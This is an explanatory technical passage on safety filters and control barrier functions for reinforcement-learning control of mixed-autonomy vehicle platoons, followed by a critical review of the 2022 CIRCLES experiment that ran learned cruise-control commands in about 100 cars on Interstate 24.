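Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method in January 2024 to five vehicles, one of them automated. In November, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control*, extended it to eight vehicles with two automated cars. Both papers require a minimum time headway, τ:

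*h* = gap − τ × own speed

To keep *h* from becoming negative, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

The positive number α sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 5 metres may shrink at up to 2.5 m/s, a margin of 1 metre at up to 0.5 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all.

The gap changes at the relative speed (speed of the car ahead minus own speed), so if the follower accelerates at *u*, *h* changes at the relative speed minus τ × *u*. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

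*u* ≤ (relative speed + α × *h*) / τ

Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the follower travels at 15 m/s, τ is 1 second, the relative speed is −3 m/s and α is 0.5. The margin *h* is 20 − 15 = 5 metres, and the limit is (−3 + 2.5) / 1 = −0.5 m/s², so the follower must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder.

If the learned policy commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter passes the command unchanged. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter adds a correction of −1.5 m/s². When several limits apply at once, the filter finds the smallest correction that satisfies them all by solving an optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

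### When the brakes cannot deliver

If the car ahead in the example is stationary, the margin remains 5 metres, so the state still counts as safe under the headway rule. But the relative speed is −15 m/s, and the limit becomes −12.5 m/s². The automated cars in the November paper can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At full braking, the follower needs 22.5 metres to stop and has only 20, so it hits the car ahead at 5 m/s.

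Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, call a function like this one a candidate control barrier function. A candidate is valid only if, in every safe state, the vehicle can perform at least one action that the condition allows. They note that no general method produces valid functions when braking is limited, so designers often use candidates without a guarantee that they are valid.

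The Singapore group set τ to 0.3 seconds, which allows a gap of only 4.5 metres at 15 m/s. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower brakes at 5 m/s² from the same instant, the follower hits the leader after 2.1 seconds, at a relative speed of 4.2 m/s.

In the January paper, Zhou and colleagues added a second limit to prevent such conflicts. It keeps the closing speed below the headway τ times the maximum deceleration, which is 1.5 m/s for a headway of 0.3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². At that closing speed and with no margin left, the headway rule requires braking at exactly 5 m/s².

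However, once the closing speed reaches 1.5 m/s, the second limit requires the follower to brake at least as hard as the car ahead, so it fails if the car ahead has stronger brakes. It also relies on an estimate of that car's acceleration. The optimisation problem in the November paper omits this limit, so its headway rule and its braking limit can contradict each other.

The filter by Xu and colleagues checks whether all the vehicles could still brake safely to a standstill after the proposed action. If they could, braking will also be safe at the next step, so the filter always has a safe option. For two cars in one lane, this check is close to comparing their braking distances, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does.

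In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the filter prevented every collision. In traffic based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered policies had a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. But the safety guarantee assumes that all vehicles cooperate and share their states and routes without delay, which human drivers don't do. The headway rule in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) doesn't require the car ahead to cooperate, because it assumes that car brakes as hard as it can.

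### Protecting the drivers behind

A safety filter can't control how a human driver accelerates, so the headway rule for the driver's gap doesn't directly limit the automated car's command. But the automated car can widen that gap by moving forward.

In the January paper, Zhou and colleagues required each human-driven car behind the automated car to have a margin at least as large as the automated car's. If the automated car keeps its margin above zero, the margins of the cars behind it stay above zero too. The difference between the margins depends on the automated car's acceleration, so the filter can enforce the requirement by setting a lower limit on that acceleration.

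Suppose three cars all travel at a steady 15 m/s, with a 20-metre gap in front of the automated car and a 14-metre gap in front of the human-driven car behind it. At a headway of 0.3 seconds, their margins are 15.5 and 9.5 metres, so the driver's margin is 6 metres too small. With α at 1, the filter has to reduce this shortfall at 6 m/s. Each 1 m/s² of acceleration by the automated car reduces it at only 0.3 m/s at that moment, so the rule requires an acceleration of 20 m/s², which is more than any ordinary car can produce.

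The filter may therefore break this limit, but with a penalty. It minimises the squared correction plus the squared shortfall, with equal weights in the January paper. If the learned policy in the example commands a constant speed, this sum is smallest when the filter commands an acceleration of 1.65 m/s² and leaves 5.5 of the required 6 m/s unmet.

The automated car's own limit stays strict, so it doesn't give up its gap to the car ahead to help the driver behind. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that safety for the human-driven cars is "not guaranteed but rather enhanced". Neither paper covers human-driven cars ahead of the first automated car, because the automated cars can't influence them.

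The November version divides the task among several automated cars. Each human driver's margin should be at least 0.4 times the combined margins of the automated cars ahead within radio range. In the paper, the effect of the automated cars' acceleration has a minus sign, which would make them brake when a driver comes too close behind. This is probably a misprint, because the automated cars accelerate in the simulations.

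### Training with the filter in place

If a filter sits outside the network, training treats it as part of the traffic. Training uses the results of the corrected commands, but has no direct information about how the network's output affected those commands. The Singapore group instead made the filter the last layer of the network, so that training can calculate how a small change in the policy or in α would change the final command.

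When the filter passes a command unchanged, a small change in the network's output changes the final command by the same amount. When the automated car's own limit is active, the final command equals that limit whatever the network outputs, so only a change in α changes it. In the first example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the limit from −0.5 to 0 m/s².

Training therefore also adjusts how early the filter intervenes. A larger α lets the car come closer before it has to brake, so the filter is more likely to require harder braking than the car can achieve. The reward penalises headways above 2.5 seconds, which could lead training to increase α.

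In the January paper, the policy with the filter also learned faster than the one without it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of actions it had to explore.

The barrier condition can also serve as a reward during training. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a penalty that grows with how far an action violates the condition, up to a cap. At a simulated intersection, this gave better results than penalties based on distance or time to collision. However, a controller trained this way can still issue an unsafe command, and without a filter on the road, the vehicle would carry it out.

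Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They point out that a filter alone doesn't change the policy, so the policy keeps outputting unsafe actions. They first train the policy with a barrier-based reward, then keep the filter on during further training and in use.

### Predicting what a driver will do

To keep a human driver's gap safe, the filter needs a prediction of how that driver will accelerate. The automated car's own headway rule uses only measured gaps and speeds, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect it.

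In the January paper, Zhou and colleagues modeled each driver as a linear formula plus a neural network that corrects it. For one simulated driver, the typical error was about 0.044 m/s², compared with 0.049 m/s² for a standard estimation method. The filter treated the prediction as exact.

In their November paper, Zhou and colleagues add a margin for error using conformal prediction. They compare the network's predictions with recorded accelerations that it hasn't trained on, and sort the errors by size. For a failure rate of 1% and 999 recorded cases, they would use the 990th smallest error as the bound. If new cases resemble the recorded ones, a new error stays within the bound at least 99% of the time. The filter then tightens its limits enough to cover errors of that size.

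The paper states that the platoon stays in the safe set with 99% probability, but the 99% applies to a single prediction, and the filter makes a new one every tenth of a second. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 errors in ten seconds stay within the bound would be only 37%. An error outside the bound needn't cause a collision, but it means that the margin at that moment was too small.

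The method also assumes that drivers behave as they did in the recorded data. In the simulations, human drivers normally follow a fixed formula based on the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars, so the network mostly has to learn that formula. A tired driver who suddenly accelerates towards the car ahead no longer follows the formula, and the prediction matters most in this emergency. The paper is inconsistent about whether the network receives the driver's latest acceleration, which would help it detect the change.

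Even a correct margin can't guarantee the driver's safety, because it tightens a limit that the filter may break.

### Two simulated emergencies

Zhou and colleagues tested the eight-vehicle platoon in two emergencies. The third and fifth cars were automated, and the platoon normally travelled at 15 m/s with 20-metre gaps.

In the braking test, a human-driven car ahead of the first automated car braked at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds. In the acceleration test, the driver behind the second automated car accelerated at 2.5 m/s² for 4.5 seconds. This acceleration takes the driver's car 25 metres further than it would have gone at constant speed, so it hits the car ahead unless that car makes room.

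The last two columns of this table come from a separate test of ordinary driving, in which the lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The speed error is the average difference from the lead car's speed.

| Control of the automated cars | Braking test | Acceleration test | Average headway | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula as the human drivers | no collision | collision | 2.29 s | 3.36 m/s |
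| Learned policy, no filter | collision | collision | 1.98 s | 3.17 m/s |
| Filter without cooperation | – | unclear | 2.34 s | 3.48 m/s |
| Cooperative filter, no error margin | – | no collision | 2.21 s | 3.69 m/s |
| Cooperative filter with error margin | no collision | no collision | 2.10 s | 3.83 m/s |

The text contradicts itself about the filter without cooperation. It first states that this filter avoids a collision but breaks the headway rule, then describes a collision. It is therefore unclear whether cooperation prevented a crash or only a gap that was too short.

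The team also varied the strength and duration of each disturbance. The filter enlarged the range of disturbances that the platoon handled safely by nearly 100% for braking and nearly 70% for acceleration, compared with the unfiltered policy. Some disturbances remained unsafe even with the filter.

These gains are partly due to a weak baseline. The unfiltered policy crashed in a braking test that the simple human-driver formula passed. The policy had trained behind a lead car whose speed changed by only about 0.2 m/s at a time, so its training probably never included hard braking. The larger highway network had the same gap in its training.

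The braking test was also mild. The car ahead braked at 3 m/s² and the automated cars could brake at 5 m/s², so the test didn't show what happens when the car ahead can brake harder than they can.

Zhou and colleagues describe the filter's effect on performance in ordinary driving as minimal. Compared with the unfiltered policy, average headway rose by only 6%, but speed error rose by 21%.

The January tests, with one automated car in the middle of five vehicles, gave similar results. When a car ahead braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds, the policy led to a crash without the filter but not with it. The filter enlarged the safe range for braking by almost 60%. It also let a driver behind accelerate safely for an average of 0.8 seconds longer.

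In another January test, the second driver behind the automated car accelerated at 1 m/s² for 4 seconds. The filter prevented a collision only when it used the learned driver model. When the driver directly behind the automated car did the same, the filter prevented a collision with or without the model. Prediction quality therefore seems to matter more for drivers further back.

All these results come from simulation. The November design assumes that every vehicle, including the human-driven ones, broadcasts its state by radio. It also needs a newly trained policy for each number and arrangement of automated cars, which Zhou and colleagues say makes it hard to use in real traffic.

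### Later work by the Singapore group

Members of the group have since applied safety filters to driving at traffic lights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined one barrier function for the gap to the car ahead with another that keeps automated cars from running red lights. In simulation, mixed platoons drove more safely and used less energy than with earlier methods.

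The group also returned to proofs in 2025, with string-stability certificates for a platoon of automated and human-driven vehicles. To handle errors in a learned model without using probabilities, Zhou and colleagues measure the model's largest error on a grid of states, then add an allowance for the states between the grid points. The allowance depends on how sharply the real system can respond to a small change, which they assume is known. For a human driver, this would mean knowing in advance how abruptly that person might react.

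In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) trained neural barrier functions and Lyapunov functions together with the controller, then checked them with a neural network verifier. Their platoon has three automated followers behind a leader. Training and verification took about 37 minutes, and they reused the result for platoons of up to 300 vehicles. Starting from scratch took two hours for six vehicles and didn't finish for 30.

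Their safety margin includes the model's largest error on the grid, but the printed formula doesn't account for states between the grid points. Every follower in this platoon is automated and shares its state, so the proof doesn't require predicting how a human would drive behind an automated car. The researchers left delays, outside disturbances and tests on real robots to future work.

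## A hundred cars with learned speed commands on a public highway

The Singapore group tested its filters only in simulation. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, ran learned controllers in about 100 cars on Interstate 24, a public highway near Nashville, Tennessee. The neural networks chose the speed and gap settings for the manufacturer's cruise control, which kept the distance to the car ahead while a human driver was ready to brake.

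The purpose was to smooth traffic and save fuel for everyone on the road. Simulations of the deployed controller showed fuel savings of up to 23%, but the road measurements don't establish how much fuel the cars saved. The team reported no formal proof for any part of the system.

### Controlled cars among human drivers

Dense traffic often isn't string stable, so one driver's light braking can grow into a stop-and-go wave that makes vehicles further back stop completely. A car that holds a steady speed and leaves a larger gap can absorb part of the wave. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) cites an earlier experiment on a circular track in which one controlled car among human drivers cut fuel use by 20–40%.

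The controlled cars were spread over five miles of ordinary traffic on the interstate. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet drove 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours over five days. At most 58 cars heading towards Nashville were under experimental control at once. They made up 2.7–3.6% of the vehicles in the three lanes they used, and one passed a given point about every 22 seconds.

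These cars were therefore not a platoon. Each one usually drove between human drivers. The cars exchanged data with a central server but not directly with each other.

Most of the fleet were Nissan Rogues. Jang and colleagues write that 100 Nissans ran the learned controller, but *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 that also included Cadillacs and Toyotas. The Toyotas ran a different controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes one that set the car's acceleration with a hand-written rule.

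### What the network received and what it chose

The server computed target speeds for each stretch of road. It combined reports from the fleet with data from INRIX, a traffic information company, whose figures were about three minutes old and averaged over roughly half a mile. The policy on each Nissan consisted of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph (97 km/h) and one for higher speeds. They received:

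- the car's own speed and its recent accelerations
- the server's target speed and recommended maximum headway
- whether the car's sensors detected a vehicle within about 80 metres
- the current speed and gap settings of the cruise control

The low-speed network also received its recent speeds and speed requests, and the target speeds 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead.

The policy's inputs don't include the gap to the car ahead or that car's speed. Earlier versions used both and commanded an acceleration directly. Lee and colleagues explain that the radar data weren't available on every car model, partly because of trade secrets. The team dropped these inputs so that the policy could run on nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

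The policy output a speed setting, which is the highest speed the cruise control may drive at, and a gap setting. The gap setting was one, two or three bars, which correspond to headways of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

### Training behind a recorded driver

The team had driven an instrumented car on the same interstate and recorded its speed in traffic ranging from stopped to free-flowing. In the simulator, a lead vehicle replayed one of these recordings on a single lane. The controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. An approximate model of the cruise control converted the policy's settings into the car's motion.

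At each time step, the reward was:

reward = 1 − *c*₁ × acceleration² − *c*₂ × (own speed − target speed)² − *c*₃ × average fuel use − *c*₄ × gap violation

Each of the four coefficients sets the weight of one penalty. The fuel term covers the controlled car and the simulated drivers behind it. The gap violation is 1 if the gap is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise.

The first version of the reward contained only penalties for fuel use and acceleration, and the trained cars crashed. A crash ended the run and so stopped the penalties. If the penalty is 0.5 points per step, a full run of 1,000 steps scores −500, while a run that ends in a crash after 10 steps scores −5. The team added the constant of 1 and the gap penalty, but the crashes continued. The crashes stopped in the third version, when the team also counted the fuel used by the following cars and trained over a longer horizon.

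This history is a good reason not to rely on the reward for safety. The final policy also had no way to measure the gap, so something else had to keep the distance.

### The limits on the speed command

Before a speed setting reached the cruise control, software limited it in two stages. It first kept the setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. It then kept the result between 20 and 73 mph (32 and 117 km/h). These examples follow from the published formula:

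| Average speed | Network's request | Setting sent to the car |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 80 mph | 65 mph |
| 60 mph | 30 mph | 45 mph |
| 10 mph | 0 mph | 20 mph |
| 0 mph | 70 mph | 20 mph |

The team added the first stage after drivers complained about comfort, and chose the second to keep the commands in a safe range. Both make the commands smoother, but neither depends on the gap to the car ahead, so they can't prevent a collision. As the last row shows, a car standing in a queue still receives a setting of 20 mph, even if the bumper ahead is 2 metres away.

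### The cruise control and the driver

The manufacturer's adaptive cruise control kept each car's distance from the vehicle ahead. According to Lee and colleagues, it drives at the speed setting when no vehicle is close ahead, and otherwise regulates the gap without exceeding that setting. A high setting therefore can't make the car hit the one ahead as long as the cruise control works properly. The network's most aggressive possible request is a high speed with the shortest gap, which any driver can also select with the steering wheel buttons.

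Jang and colleagues' safety argument is that control through these settings "depends on stock safety behaviors in order to protect vehicle occupants". They had written their own failsafe for the earlier acceleration-based policy, which braked at 3 m/s² when the car came too close to the one ahead, for example when the gap was 30 metres and both cars were travelling at 30 m/s. They used this failsafe to improve training in simulation, and noted that the real cars had many others.

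The last layer was the driver, who steered, switched the system on and off like ordinary cruise control, and could brake at any time. The consortium trained 170 drivers in person. The drivers had to be ready to take over with little warning, because some events can switch off the cruise control. With the Toyota controller, the driver then had to restore a suitable gap by hand before switching the system on again.

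An emergency stop shows how much can depend on the driver. Adaptive cruise control usually limits its own braking for comfort. Suppose it starts to brake at 3 m/s² half a second after the leader begins to brake at 7 m/s², with both cars at 25 m/s. Without help, the follower needs a gap of 72 metres, which is more than any of the three settings provides. If the driver also brakes at 7 m/s², the time available depends on the setting:

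| Gap setting | Headway | Gap at 25 m/s | Driver must brake within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bar | 1.2 s | 30 m | 1.8 s |
| Two bars | 1.5 s | 37.5 m | 2.5 s |
| Three bars | 2.0 s | 50 m | 3.8 s |

These times are calculations from the braking formula using assumed braking performance, not measurements on the Nissans. An automatic emergency brake would make safety depend less on the driver. But if the cruise control brakes this gently, the safety argument can't rely on it alone, and the network's choice of gap setting affects how much time the driver has.

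### What the team checked

The team tested the controllers in simulation, compared the original network's outputs with those of the converted network running on the vehicle software, and ran test drives with a laptop connected. These checks can find software faults, but they don't prove that the cars will always keep a minimum gap.

A proof would be difficult even with the methods from the earlier sections. The network doesn't receive the gap, so proving that its commands respect a minimum-distance constraint would also require a model of the cruise control. The cruise control can override an unsafe request, as a shield does, but the manufacturer's rule is secret and has no published proof. The team's model of the cruise control was approximate, so a proof based on it might not apply to the real car.

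The system had many faults during the test week. On Monday, when the team tested the learned controller on five cars, the cruise control responded late and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was standing still. On Wednesday, the server was offline for about ten minutes, and the system identified some cars driving away from Nashville as driving towards it. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. The system worked as intended on Friday, after the team changed how the server stored its results.

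None of these faults disabled the cruise control's gap-keeping, which is the main advantage of putting it outside the experimental software. The published log of the week lists no collisions, but it also omits the number of driver interventions and the smallest gap. Even zero collisions in all 1,022 hours would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one per 340 hours.

### Fuel savings in simulation

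Jang and colleagues simulated the deployed controller with 4% of cars under control. The ranges in this table cover two versions of the server's speed planner:

| Traffic | Miles per gallon without control | With control | Fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 3% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0–49.2 | 17–23% |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | none |

In another simulation, based on a recorded drive through congestion, fuel economy rose by 9.1%. This is the source of the figure of about 9% in the paper's conclusion. The simulated controlled cars opened gaps ahead, and the stopped part of each wave became shorter.

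These figures all come from a single lane in which every human driver follows a formula. In real traffic, other drivers can move into the larger gaps. The team had a lane-changing model to test for this, but the table doesn't show how much of the saving would remain when drivers change lanes.

### What the cameras recorded

The measured data come from I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the interstate. It recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. The cameras don't measure fuel use, so the team estimated it from the slope of the road and each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration.

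Jang and colleagues could not observe the same traffic without the controlled cars, and they considered traffic too different from day to day for a fair comparison. They instead grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had a lower average speed, less variation in speed and lower estimated fuel consumption than vehicles further back.

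On Friday, they also compared the scatter of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic. Their measure of scatter was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This measure grows with the square of the area the data cover, so the area was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

Smoothing would produce this pattern, but part of it could arise without smoothing. If a controlled car passes every 22 seconds, the cars are 220 metres apart in traffic moving at 10 m/s and 660 metres apart at 30 m/s. Vehicles far behind a controlled car are therefore more likely to be in fast traffic. This could explain the differences in average speed, though it doesn't as easily explain the smaller variation.

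The fuel comparison has a related problem. The description suggests that the estimates are per second, and if so, lower consumption close behind a controlled car could simply reflect lower speed. For example, a car that burns 1 gram per second at 20 m/s and one that burns 1.25 grams per second at 25 m/s both use 50 grams per kilometre.

The team also compared days, despite their own warning. They treated Tuesday as a day without controlled cars, although eight cars were testing the controller and bad weather may have affected the traffic. According to the text, speed varied less on Friday than on Tuesday, but the standard deviation in the caption of Friday's chart is higher. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

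Later work hasn't settled the question. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses virtual vehicles and nine weeks of traffic recorded on the same road in 2024, so it estimates what smoothing could achieve rather than what the 2022 cars did. *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025) still finds a "fundamental gap" in how researchers evaluate wave-smoothing methods under realistic conditions.

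### Does the network need to be trusted?

The main advantage of this arrangement is that a bad network can't easily cause a collision with the car ahead, so the team could change the software quickly. Nice and colleagues report tens of software versions in five days, six of them on more than 50 vehicles. The team would have had to repeat any proof about the network for each retrained version, while the cruise control stayed the same. The added equipment cost less than 3% of the price of a car.

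However, this protection only covers the distance to the car in front. A network that kept commanding a very low speed could slow the car to 20 mph on an open motorway, because the lower limit falls as the car slows, and the drivers behind would have to react. The low-speed network had a milder form of this fault in simulation, where it drove at 47–52 mph in free-flowing traffic moving at 72 mph. The team solved this by switching to the other network above 60 mph, but the cruise control would not have corrected it.

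The outer layers also have limits that the researchers can't inspect or change. To learn how hard the cruise control brakes, or when it switches itself off, an operator has to rely on the manufacturer or measure it, and the manufacturer may change this behaviour in a later model. A control barrier function, by contrast, has an explicit safety condition, so others can check when it fails.

The gaps are too long for close platooning. The shortest setting gives 30 metres at 90 km/h, five times the largest gap in the SARTRE demonstration, so the following vehicle loses most of the benefit of reduced air resistance. To shorten the gap, engineers would have to bypass the production gap setting, and the learned controller or a new safety layer would then have to keep the distance. The driver would also be a weaker backup, because there would be little time to notice and brake. With a 6-metre gap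 at 90 km/h, a follower that keeps its speed hits a leader braking at 7 m/s² after 1.3 seconds. The arrangement also needs an attentive driver in every vehicle, whereas the platoon operators in China expect most of their savings from removing drivers.
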